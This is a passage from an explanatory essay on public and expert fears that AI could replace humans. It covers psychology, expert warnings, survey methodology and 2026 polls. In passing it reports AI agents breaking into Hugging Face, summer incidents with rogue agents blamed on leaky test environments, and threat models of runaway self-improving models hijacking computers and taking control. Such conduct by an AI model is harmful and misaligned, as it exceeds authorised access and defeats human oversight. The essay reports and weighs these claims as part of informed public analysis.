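To explain these differences, Dong and colleagues asked people how much each job needed qualities such as warmth, fairness and imagination, and how far AI could have them. The more AI seemed to fall short of what a job needed, the more people feared it in that job. Someone who wants fair judges and thinks machines can't be fair will fear an AI judge, but someone who also wants fair judges and has seen the local ones take bribes may not. Differences between countries in what people expected of the jobs and of AI helped predict which countries were more afraid.

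These are fears about machines replacing people at work, and mostly that the machines would do the work badly. Together with Gray and Wegner's experiments, they also suggest that a reassuring machine may be hard to design. People fear an AI care worker that lacks warmth, but they may find one that seems to really feel something even more disturbing.

Fiction may also explain the differences. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western stories, such as the Terminator, with Japanese fiction, which more often shows a friend or tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon. Japan's low level of fear in Dong's survey fits this contrast. However, Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which Japanese participants disliked androids more than Americans or Australians did, and another that found few differences between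 Japan and the United States. The robots in a country's fiction are therefore a poor guide to how its people will react to a lifelike one.

### Whether explaining a fear discredits it

The fear of replacement may be justified even if it comes from creepy faces, injured pride and old films. Dismissing it because of its origins confuses where a belief came from with whether it is true, a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A mushroom that someone refuses to eat because it looks disgusting may still be poisonous.

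Knowing the cause of a fear can show that the fear is not evidence of danger. Suppose 80% of people would feel uneasy about a certain robot if it were dangerous, and 80% would feel just as uneasy if it were harmless. Their unease is then not evidence that the robot is dangerous or that it is safe, and somebody has to examine the robot to find out.

Some of the experiments tested features that have little to do with whether a machine could take control, such as a human face or a rumour that a computer feels hunger, so reactions to these features deserve little weight. But people also reacted to a machine's ability to outperform them or ignore their commands, which is highly relevant to whether it could take control. Their fear was partly a response to relevant information, even though the information in the videos was exaggerated.

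The main arguments for the fear also don't depend on anyone's feelings, and neither do their flaws. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion is missing a premise, and the argument from instrumental goals may prove less than its defenders think. Confidence that machines will remain harmless has psychological causes too. People who own shares in an AI company, or have spent their careers building AI, want to believe that it will turn out well, though that doesn't make them wrong.

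Psychology also helps explain why people dismiss dangers they have never experienced. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It works reasonably well for common events but badly for rare or new ones. The economist Justin Gallagher found that purchases of flood insurance in US communities jumped in the year after a flood, then fell steadily back to their old level. People in nearby communities that had not flooded but received the same local television also bought more insurance, at about a third of the rate. They were probably responding more to the memory of the flood than to any change in the danger.

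The availability heuristic should make people underrate the chance that machines will replace humanity, because nobody can remember it happening. This does not show that the danger is real, since people have no memories of imaginary dangers either. Films complicate the effect by supplying vivid examples of some dangers and hardly any of others. Someone who has watched many films about robot armies may find a revolt too easy to imagine, but may never have considered that government staff could slowly forget how to do their work without software.

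## Warnings and doubts among experts, 2014 to 2026

Since 2014, warnings that machines might replace people have come from scientists and company heads as well as from films. In December of that year, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He said that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

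Hawking was right that human genes change slowly, but people adapt to technology by retraining, passing laws and installing safety equipment, which takes years rather than millennia. Their position is therefore less hopeless than his comparison suggests, though institutions could still fall behind machines that improved every month.

Early in 2015, some months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the remark. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought either problem might arise one day but nobody could usefully work on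 it yet, and he considered lost jobs a more pressing concern. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that people were already spending heavily on getting to Mars, so someone should work out what they would breathe when they arrived.

Ng's remark suited the systems of 2015, which could label photographs and transcribe speech but could not hold much of a conversation. But it gave no way to tell when to start work.

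### Letters and statements, 2023 to 2025

After ChatGPT came out, experts began to issue joint warnings. In March 2023, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter calling for developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading developer paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

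That May, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. People who agreed on little else could sign because the statement gave no probability and proposed no law. Elsewhere that year, Bengio put the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%.

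LeCun told reporters in June 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". Nobody had invented human-level AI, so he thought asking how to make it safe was like asking how to make a jet engine safe in 1930, before jet engines existed. The history of jets supports him, since engineers made them safe by building and testing them. But a failed jet engine destroys one aircraft at most, and engineers can then try again, whereas the people who signed the statement feared a failure that nobody would survive to correct.

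In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but Altman and Amodei did not. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. His objection has some force, since a regulator would need to recognise a superintelligence before anyone had built one.

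For most of the two years before the summer of 2026, people who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the public argument to the doubters, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Attention had moved to AI's economic promise and risks.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei

In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay that described the arrival of superhuman machines as a turbulent "rite of passage" for humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he warned of civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and sensibly. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A resignation in September drew more attention than either the essay or the employees' request.

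Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed the next day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

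Both men were talking about machines that did not exist yet. Hubinger called the risk from present models low in a follow-up reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, and said he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. But he told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

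More senior people supported them. Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for more outside observers inside AI companies and for cooperation among companies and countries. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of runaway models could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People could recover from such a disaster, so it would not by itself mean that machines had replaced humans in control.

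Altman agreed with Amodei about the pace. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought the proposed joint slowdown was too weak, because a company that believed the warning could stop without waiting for the others. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on a US poll, points out that an agreement among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to slow down could look like collusion between competitors under US antitrust law.

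### What the doubters of 2026 said

LeCun, who had by then left Meta to found AMI Labs, still had "zero concerns". He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that leaky and badly designed test environments had caused the summer's "totally preventable" incidents, and that the agents had done exactly what people asked.

He may well be right about the cause, but as with Wiener's war machine, that is less reassuring than he suggests. An accident that better engineering would have prevented can happen again if hurried companies keep building leaky environments.

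In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) argued that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could fight a hostile system with friendly ones of similar power. The first claim conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and Franzen offers no reason to think that intelligence brings concern for people. His second claim is better, but it assumes that someone has made the friendly systems reliably friendly. He worried more about people using AI to hurt one another.

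Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but called Coxon's account of the companies plausible and disconcerting. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* also reports his view that most people in AI who expect extinction know very little about the fields their scenarios depend on. Someone who predicts that a machine will design a deadly virus, for example, should know how hard it is to make one and spread it.

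In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objected to the public's assumption that whoever makes a technology knows best what it will do. Drawing on the linguist Emily Bender, he argued that predicting a technology's effects on society requires many other kinds of expertise. This is a good reason to consult more people, but engineers are still best placed to judge how fast their own systems are improving.

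### Wang's warning against a handover

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was "arriving" and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, in which AI would replace them in control. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. Independent mathematicians considered the proof almost certainly valid, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*.

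Wang reasoned that AI research is much less demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so models would soon be able to do that research and improve themselves. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement. But AI research and mathematical proof are hard in different ways. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, whereas an AI researcher often has to run an expensive experiment to learn whether an idea works. Wang himself listed experimentation among the abilities that models still lacked.

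He also criticised colleagues for "lazy thinking" when they treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of the essay but pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or asked governments to make it do so. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the US negotiated with China. Common Dreams reported his reply along with one from the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who denied that superintelligence was coming and thought the danger came from the people who own the software.

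Wang replied in a post the next day that "this path is not inevitable" (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). He wrote that Meta had delayed its model Muse for months over safety, and that Mark Zuckerberg had asked every company, including Meta, to use most of its computing power for customers instead of recursive self-improvement. Wang still didn't say what Meta would do if the others refused.

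### What the surveys found

Public statements come from people who chose to speak, so they are a poor guide to what most researchers think. The organisation AI Impacts has tried to find out by surveying researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes these results.

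| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers included | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Average chance | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even odds that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even odds that every occupation can be automated | 2116 | 2098 |

Although the median doubled, the average rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. In 2024, across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median would not have reached 10% if slightly more people had answered 5%. The average is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers, including 26% who gave at least 25%.

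The 2024 survey went to 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. Nobody knows whether the other 90% worry more or less than those who replied. Researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for people to survey. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. Grace, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, argues that people trust the surveys less than they should because they misunderstand the method. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the concern that researchers optimistic about what AI can achieve may be over-represented.

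A newer survey suggests that worry has turned into support for action. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. Researchers are less united about how the danger would arise. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, found them divided over whether and when recursive improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion.

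The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, got lower estimates in a tournament it ran in 2022. AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events, gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the specialists gave 12% and the superforecasters about 2%.

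The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, forecasters and members of the public, and checks their short-term predictions against what happens. The panel's median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Bloomberg, which considers the panel the best available attempt at forecasting AI, concluded that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds that it will are worryingly high. Forecasters who predict elections or inflation well may not do as well with an unprecedented event, so the superforecasters' lower estimates aren't conclusive either.

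### What a probability of extinction measures

A stated probability of extinction only measures how strongly someone believes it will happen. Doctors can estimate a smoker's chance of lung cancer from how many smokers develop it, but there are no comparable data on civilisations that built superintelligence. Such a probability is also almost impossible to check. If people are still alive in 2036, that won't show that Hubinger's estimate of slightly over 10% was wrong, because it allowed a nearly 90% chance of survival.

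Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and complains that a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. That is a fair warning about where the numbers come from, but a number at least lets other people see what someone believes and ask why. Words alone hide disagreement, because Christiano's "meaningful risk" could be 2% or 40%, and a government would sensibly respond very differently to each.

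Expert estimates of AI risk are hard to compare because they refer to different outcomes. Amodei gave a 10 to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation, an outcome many people could survive. The AI Impacts question combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so it covers machines taking control from humans as well as replacing them as a species. A respondent could answer 10% while thinking extinction itself very unlikely.

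Estimates of the risk also depend on the period they cover. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this in its summary to "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. A constant risk of 10% a decade would amount to about 27% over thirty years, so people who agree about the danger can give quite different figures if they have different periods in mind.

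Some estimates also depend on what people do. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI as reportedly estimating a 70% risk within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agrees with him, but thinks a slowdown is as likely as not and would cut the risk to 10%, would put the overall risk at 40%. Irving gave no period for his figure of about 50%, so it is hard to say whether he is more or less worried than Williams.

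Even carefully worded questions produce inconsistent answers. One version of the question in the 2023 survey asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question, although the broader question covered that cause and all others involving AI. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%. The gap in the table between automating every task and automating every occupation is even stranger, because occupations consist of tasks.

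*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The 10% figure matches the latest human median, but it is hardly independent confirmation, because the models were trained on text in which people had been repeating such numbers for years.

### Whether companies gain from the warnings

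Many critics suspect that companies warn about extinction because it is good for business. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that insiders who say their product could end humanity are claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reported that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected some "PR and marketing" as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

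The view that these warnings are marketing does not explain the events of 2026 well. The warnings led politicians to demand pauses just when the companies needed to grow, and Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares that year because of safety concerns. Even LeCun, who dismisses the warnings, called them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Altman also made his 2015 remark before he had an AI company to promote, although he had one soon afterward.

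Individuals have different incentives from companies. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable AI companies. People who speak out can also gain from podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. But some staff at the leading companies and at the UK's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear that their work could cause serious harm, and it is hard to see what they would gain by pretending.

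Sincere people can still be wrong, and AI companies may employ an unusual number of worried people. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so their company has attracted staff who shared their concerns. Samuel Marks, who works on supervising advanced models at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. That may be because they know more about the technology, or because the most worried people joined early and stayed.

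LeCun worries less about extinction than about large companies shaping regulation to keep out smaller rivals, as De Agostini (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*. The worry is plausible, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for outside evaluators, while a new one may not be able to. Amodei could believe everything in his essay and still benefit from rules based on it. LeCun also has an interest, because AMI Labs is developing an alternative to the language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and strict rules could make that work harder.

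Companies' actions are better evidence of their beliefs than their statements. Meta delayed Muse and OpenAI put off selling shares, and both probably lost something by waiting. But neither company has stopped trying to build superintelligence, and most of the executives who signed the 2023 statement did not sign the 2025 call for a ban. Coxon's explanation fits this behaviour best. He thinks people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they have to build superintelligence first. That belief may be sincere even though it is convenient for a company that wants to keep building.

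The best answer to the suspicion comes from people the companies do not pay. Bengio is an academic, and most of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys probably don't work at a frontier company, though excitement about AI benefits many of their careers. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former staff of leading AI companies, whom it had found through its own contacts. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The median answer in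 the latest AI Impacts survey was also 10%, but that question covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

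## What the public says it fears, 2021 to 2026

AI Impacts asks researchers for a probability, but pollsters usually ask the public to choose among a few answers, such as "high risk" or "somewhat concerned". Many polls also cover only one harm at a time, which makes it hard to tell whether people fear replacement more than they fear harmful tools. An Ipsos poll of 2,545 US adults, conducted for ABC News and the *Washington Post* on 9–13 October 2026, is more useful because it covered both.

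### Five risks in one poll

*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC account carried by The Pulse of NH, gives the share of people who saw a high risk of each result. The last column lists the kinds of harm and replacement each result could involve.

| Possible result of AI's growth | High risk | What it could involve |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Criminals using a tool, or agents acting alone |
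| Many jobs disappearing | 65% | Replacement at work |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | Dependence, perhaps replacement in control |
| More economic inequality | 54% | Owners gaining more than workers |
| Human extinction | 33% | Replacement as a species, if machines carry on |

The hacking figure could reflect either fear, since some people may have pictured criminals and others the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Hacking also frightened Americans before agents could do much of it. Chapman University's annual survey asks Americans how much they fear dozens of things. In 2024, cyberterrorism ranked third, behind corrupt government officials and a loved one becoming seriously ill, and nothing about AI made the top ten.

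Only the question about jobs clearly measures fear of replacement. "Losing the ability to make their own decisions" could mean losing control to machines, but many people probably thought of losing a skill, like a student who can't write an essay without a chatbot. The extinction question also covers extinction without replacement, because it doesn't specify what happens to the machines.

The answers may also reflect people's general opinion of AI more than their view of each separate risk. About as many people saw a high risk of extinction as saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier (34%), although chatbots already do that for many of their users. Someone who dislikes AI may choose the gloomier answer each time. In the same poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but only 49% called it bad for them personally.

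Democrats and Republicans differed less in their fear of extinction than in their fear of inequality. Forty percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. For inequality, the figures were 66% and 36%.

### Why three polls gave 33%, 63% and 73%

Two other polls that autumn seemed to find far more fear of extinction. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Cumhuriyet's Turkish-language report, *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, gives Quinnipiac's sample size as 1,202.

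| Poll | What people rated | Strongest answers | With the milder answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 37% (17% "almost certain", 20% "significant") | 63% (adding 26% "moderate") |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% "very concerned" | 73% (adding 35% "somewhat concerned") |
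| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos, 9–13 October | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" | Not in ABC's account |

The strongest answers in the three polls are within five points of one another. The headline figures differ mostly because two of them include milder answers and the third doesn't. ABC's questions about benefits evidently had a middle answer, since 13% saw a big chance of many new jobs and 52% saw little or no chance, which leaves about a third of people in between. If the questions about risk had one too, many of the 67% who didn't see a high risk of extinction may still have seen some risk. The 33% who did may also combine two answers, because iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech article that draws on the *Post*'s report, describes other risks in the poll as "high or very high".

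The wording of the questions also affects the results. Quinnipiac asked about concern, and a person can be very concerned about a house fire while thinking one unlikely. It also asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to agree with than a claim that AI will probably kill everyone. Fewer people agreed when a pollster asked about likelihood instead. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction because of AI was likely. But that poll ended on 3 June, before the summer's incidents and the September warnings, so some of the difference may be because people changed their minds.

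On a cautious reading, the three polls suggest that a little over a third of US adults were seriously worried about human survival in the autumn of 2026, and that roughly another quarter to a third were worried, but less so. This doesn't show that the public is more worried than the experts, because someone could reasonably call the AI researchers' latest median answer of 10% a high risk.

### People using AI, or AI acting alone

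Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. More people chose humans (52%) than agents (33%). This is consistent with the 73% who were concerned about survival, because people could use AI to threaten survival, for example by designing a weapon. If everyone answered both questions, at least 25% of the sample (73 + 52 − 100) were both concerned about survival and more worried about human misuse than about agents.

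Making people choose can exaggerate a difference, since someone very worried about both still has to pick one. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a mid-September poll. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

Both polls' comparisons leave out accidents like the one that killed Elaine Herzberg, which involved no malicious person and no machine with a plan of its own. Quinnipiac's question also had no suitable answer for someone worried about COMPAS or a biased hiring program, so the 52% measures fear of misuse rather than fear of bad tools in general.

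Poll questions about particular areas of life measure concerns closer to those about ordinary tools. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) subtracted the share of people who expected harm from the share who expected benefits in 13 areas. Privacy and data security scored lowest, at −63 points, followed by children's safety online at −50 and jobs at −46. Only medical research had a positive score, at +41. The fear of losing privacy is a fear of tools, because a company can invade someone's privacy with a very simple program, and it exceeded the fear of lost jobs in both polls.

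An older Reuters/Ipsos poll, from August 2025, asked about loss of control as well as misuse. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports that, of more than 4,400 adults surveyed, 77% worried that US rivals would use AI to cause political chaos, 71% worried that it would put large numbers of people permanently out of work, and 67% thought it would have consequences beyond human control. Misuse again came first, but only ten points ahead of loss of control. Both worries were common enough that the people who fear harmful tools and the people who fear replacement are mostly the same.

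### Which fears have grown

The three autumn polls asked different questions, so their results can't show a trend. Pew, a US research organisation, has used the same question since 2021, asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. It has hardly moved since. Pew Research Center (2026) put it at 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, a difference that could easily be chance. The latest survey ended on 28 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

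The fear of replacement at work has grown more recently. According to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026), the share of people who told Quinnipiac they expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% over the same period. It was 53% in September, so a summer of rogue agents and a month of warnings about extinction had no visible effect on it. People may have thought that agents breaking into a software company had little to do with their daily lives.

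People seem to expect other workers to lose their jobs first. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but workers did not expect their own jobs to disappear. Both beliefs can be right, since a few million lost jobs would leave most workers employed. By June 2026, half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work (Lange and Rozen, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). That question covered the whole household, so the result doesn't show that workers had changed their minds about their own jobs.

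Personal accounts of job loss can also mislead. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of people aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios notes that research suggests the actual share of people who lost jobs this way is smaller, and much of the gap could come from counting people the respondents know. Suppose only 0.6% of people had lost a job this way, and each respondent knew 50 people well enough to hear about it. The chance that at least one of the 51 had lost a job would be 1 − 0.994⁵¹, or about 26%. Even if every respondent were telling the truth, the poll figure would be more than 40 times the actual rate.

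Concern about AI ending humanity has grown among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

Liberals and conservatives heard about the same incidents and warnings, so those alone can't explain the split. It may be partly because President Trump supports the industry and has called the warnings a hoax. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in late 2024 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust AI to act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%. By October 2026, in the ABC poll, Democrats were clearly more likely to call AI bad for society. A change that quick looks more like people following their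 party than reassessing machines. It doesn't show which side is right, since conservatives may also be following their party in discounting a real danger.

This split disappears among the most frightened people. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down Politico's results by how people voted in 2024, and 17% of both Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two groups differed mainly on the next answer, "significant" risk, which 26% of Harris's voters and 17% of Trump's chose.

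### Other countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world on general questions about AI. When Pew put its question to people in 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. In 2024, the market-research company Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 83% of people in China agreed, compared with 39% in the United States.

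These questions cover AI in daily life, which mostly means tools, so they can't show whether South Koreans are also less afraid of extinction. The Chinese figure is especially uncertain because Ipsos surveys people online, and in some countries its respondents are richer, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. They may also have more to gain from AI. Still, South Korea is a rich country where nearly everyone is online, and its people are much less worried than Americans. Dong and colleagues' survey about AI in particular jobs likewise found more fear in the United States than in Japan or China. Wealth and access to technology therefore don't explain the differences very well.

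### Whether worried people act on it

Many people who worry about AI use it anyway. In the June 2026 poll that Lange and Rozen describe, 73% were worried about its increased use and 40% used it regularly, so at least 13% of Americans did both. The overlap is probably much larger, because Rutgers University found that 48% of daily users were worried, compared with 50% of all adults.

How much people use AI makes more difference to what they expect from it overall. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. Experience may have reassured the heavy users, or people who already liked AI may have used it more. The first explanation fits poorly with the national trend, because the March edition of Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports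 that Americans' use of AI had increased while their opinion of it had worsened.

Using a chatbot is weak evidence that someone's fear of AI is insincere. One customer who cancels a subscription doesn't slow the industry down. An accountant who fears replacement may use a chatbot because she expects to lose her job sooner if she doesn't. She may also think the chatbot is harmless but a later machine won't be.

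Voting is a better test, because voters can at least hope to change what companies are allowed to do. In an April 2026 poll published by Puck (2026), only 3% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 46% named the cost of living. Jain found that 6% named AI in June, and that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Since 27% thought extinction was likely, about 2% of voters both thought so and ranked AI in their top two. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction was likely, hardly more than the 6% of voters in general.

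Some of those people probably said "likely" without thinking much about it. But voters treat other threats to human survival in much the same way. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% included nuclear war and 34% included climate change. In Puck's poll, only 10% named national security as a top issue and 6% named the environment. Expenses like rent are more immediate, and many people may doubt that their vote would do much to prevent a nuclear war or stop a superintelligence.

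People support action when a pollster suggests it. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Respondents give up nothing by answering this way, and their answers conflict with other things people want. CBS News found that most Americans also thought the US must develop AI faster than China. When people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll had to choose between safe development and staying in the lead, 73% chose safe development, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

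People in dozens of states have protested against data centres, and New York and Texas have paused permits for large sites. The share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and heavy users of AI were about as opposed as people who never used it. But in Quinnipiac's March poll, Birnbaum reports, opponents mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise, which would be equally relevant to data centres that don't run AI.

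## What the systems of 2026 can and cannot do

Much of the public's worry concerns machines that do not exist yet, so it matters how far existing ones have advanced. To replace people in control or as a species, machines would at least have to solve problems nobody had prepared them for, work for long periods without help, build better successors, keep running when people wanted them off, and do the jobs that give people income and influence. They would also have to run the mines and factories that robots cannot yet run.

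Researchers have tried to measure each of the five, but their results go out of date within months. Changing the software around a model can also matter as much as changing the model itself.

### Unfamiliar problems

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a collection of small video games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. The best AI model scored about 0.5% at release, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

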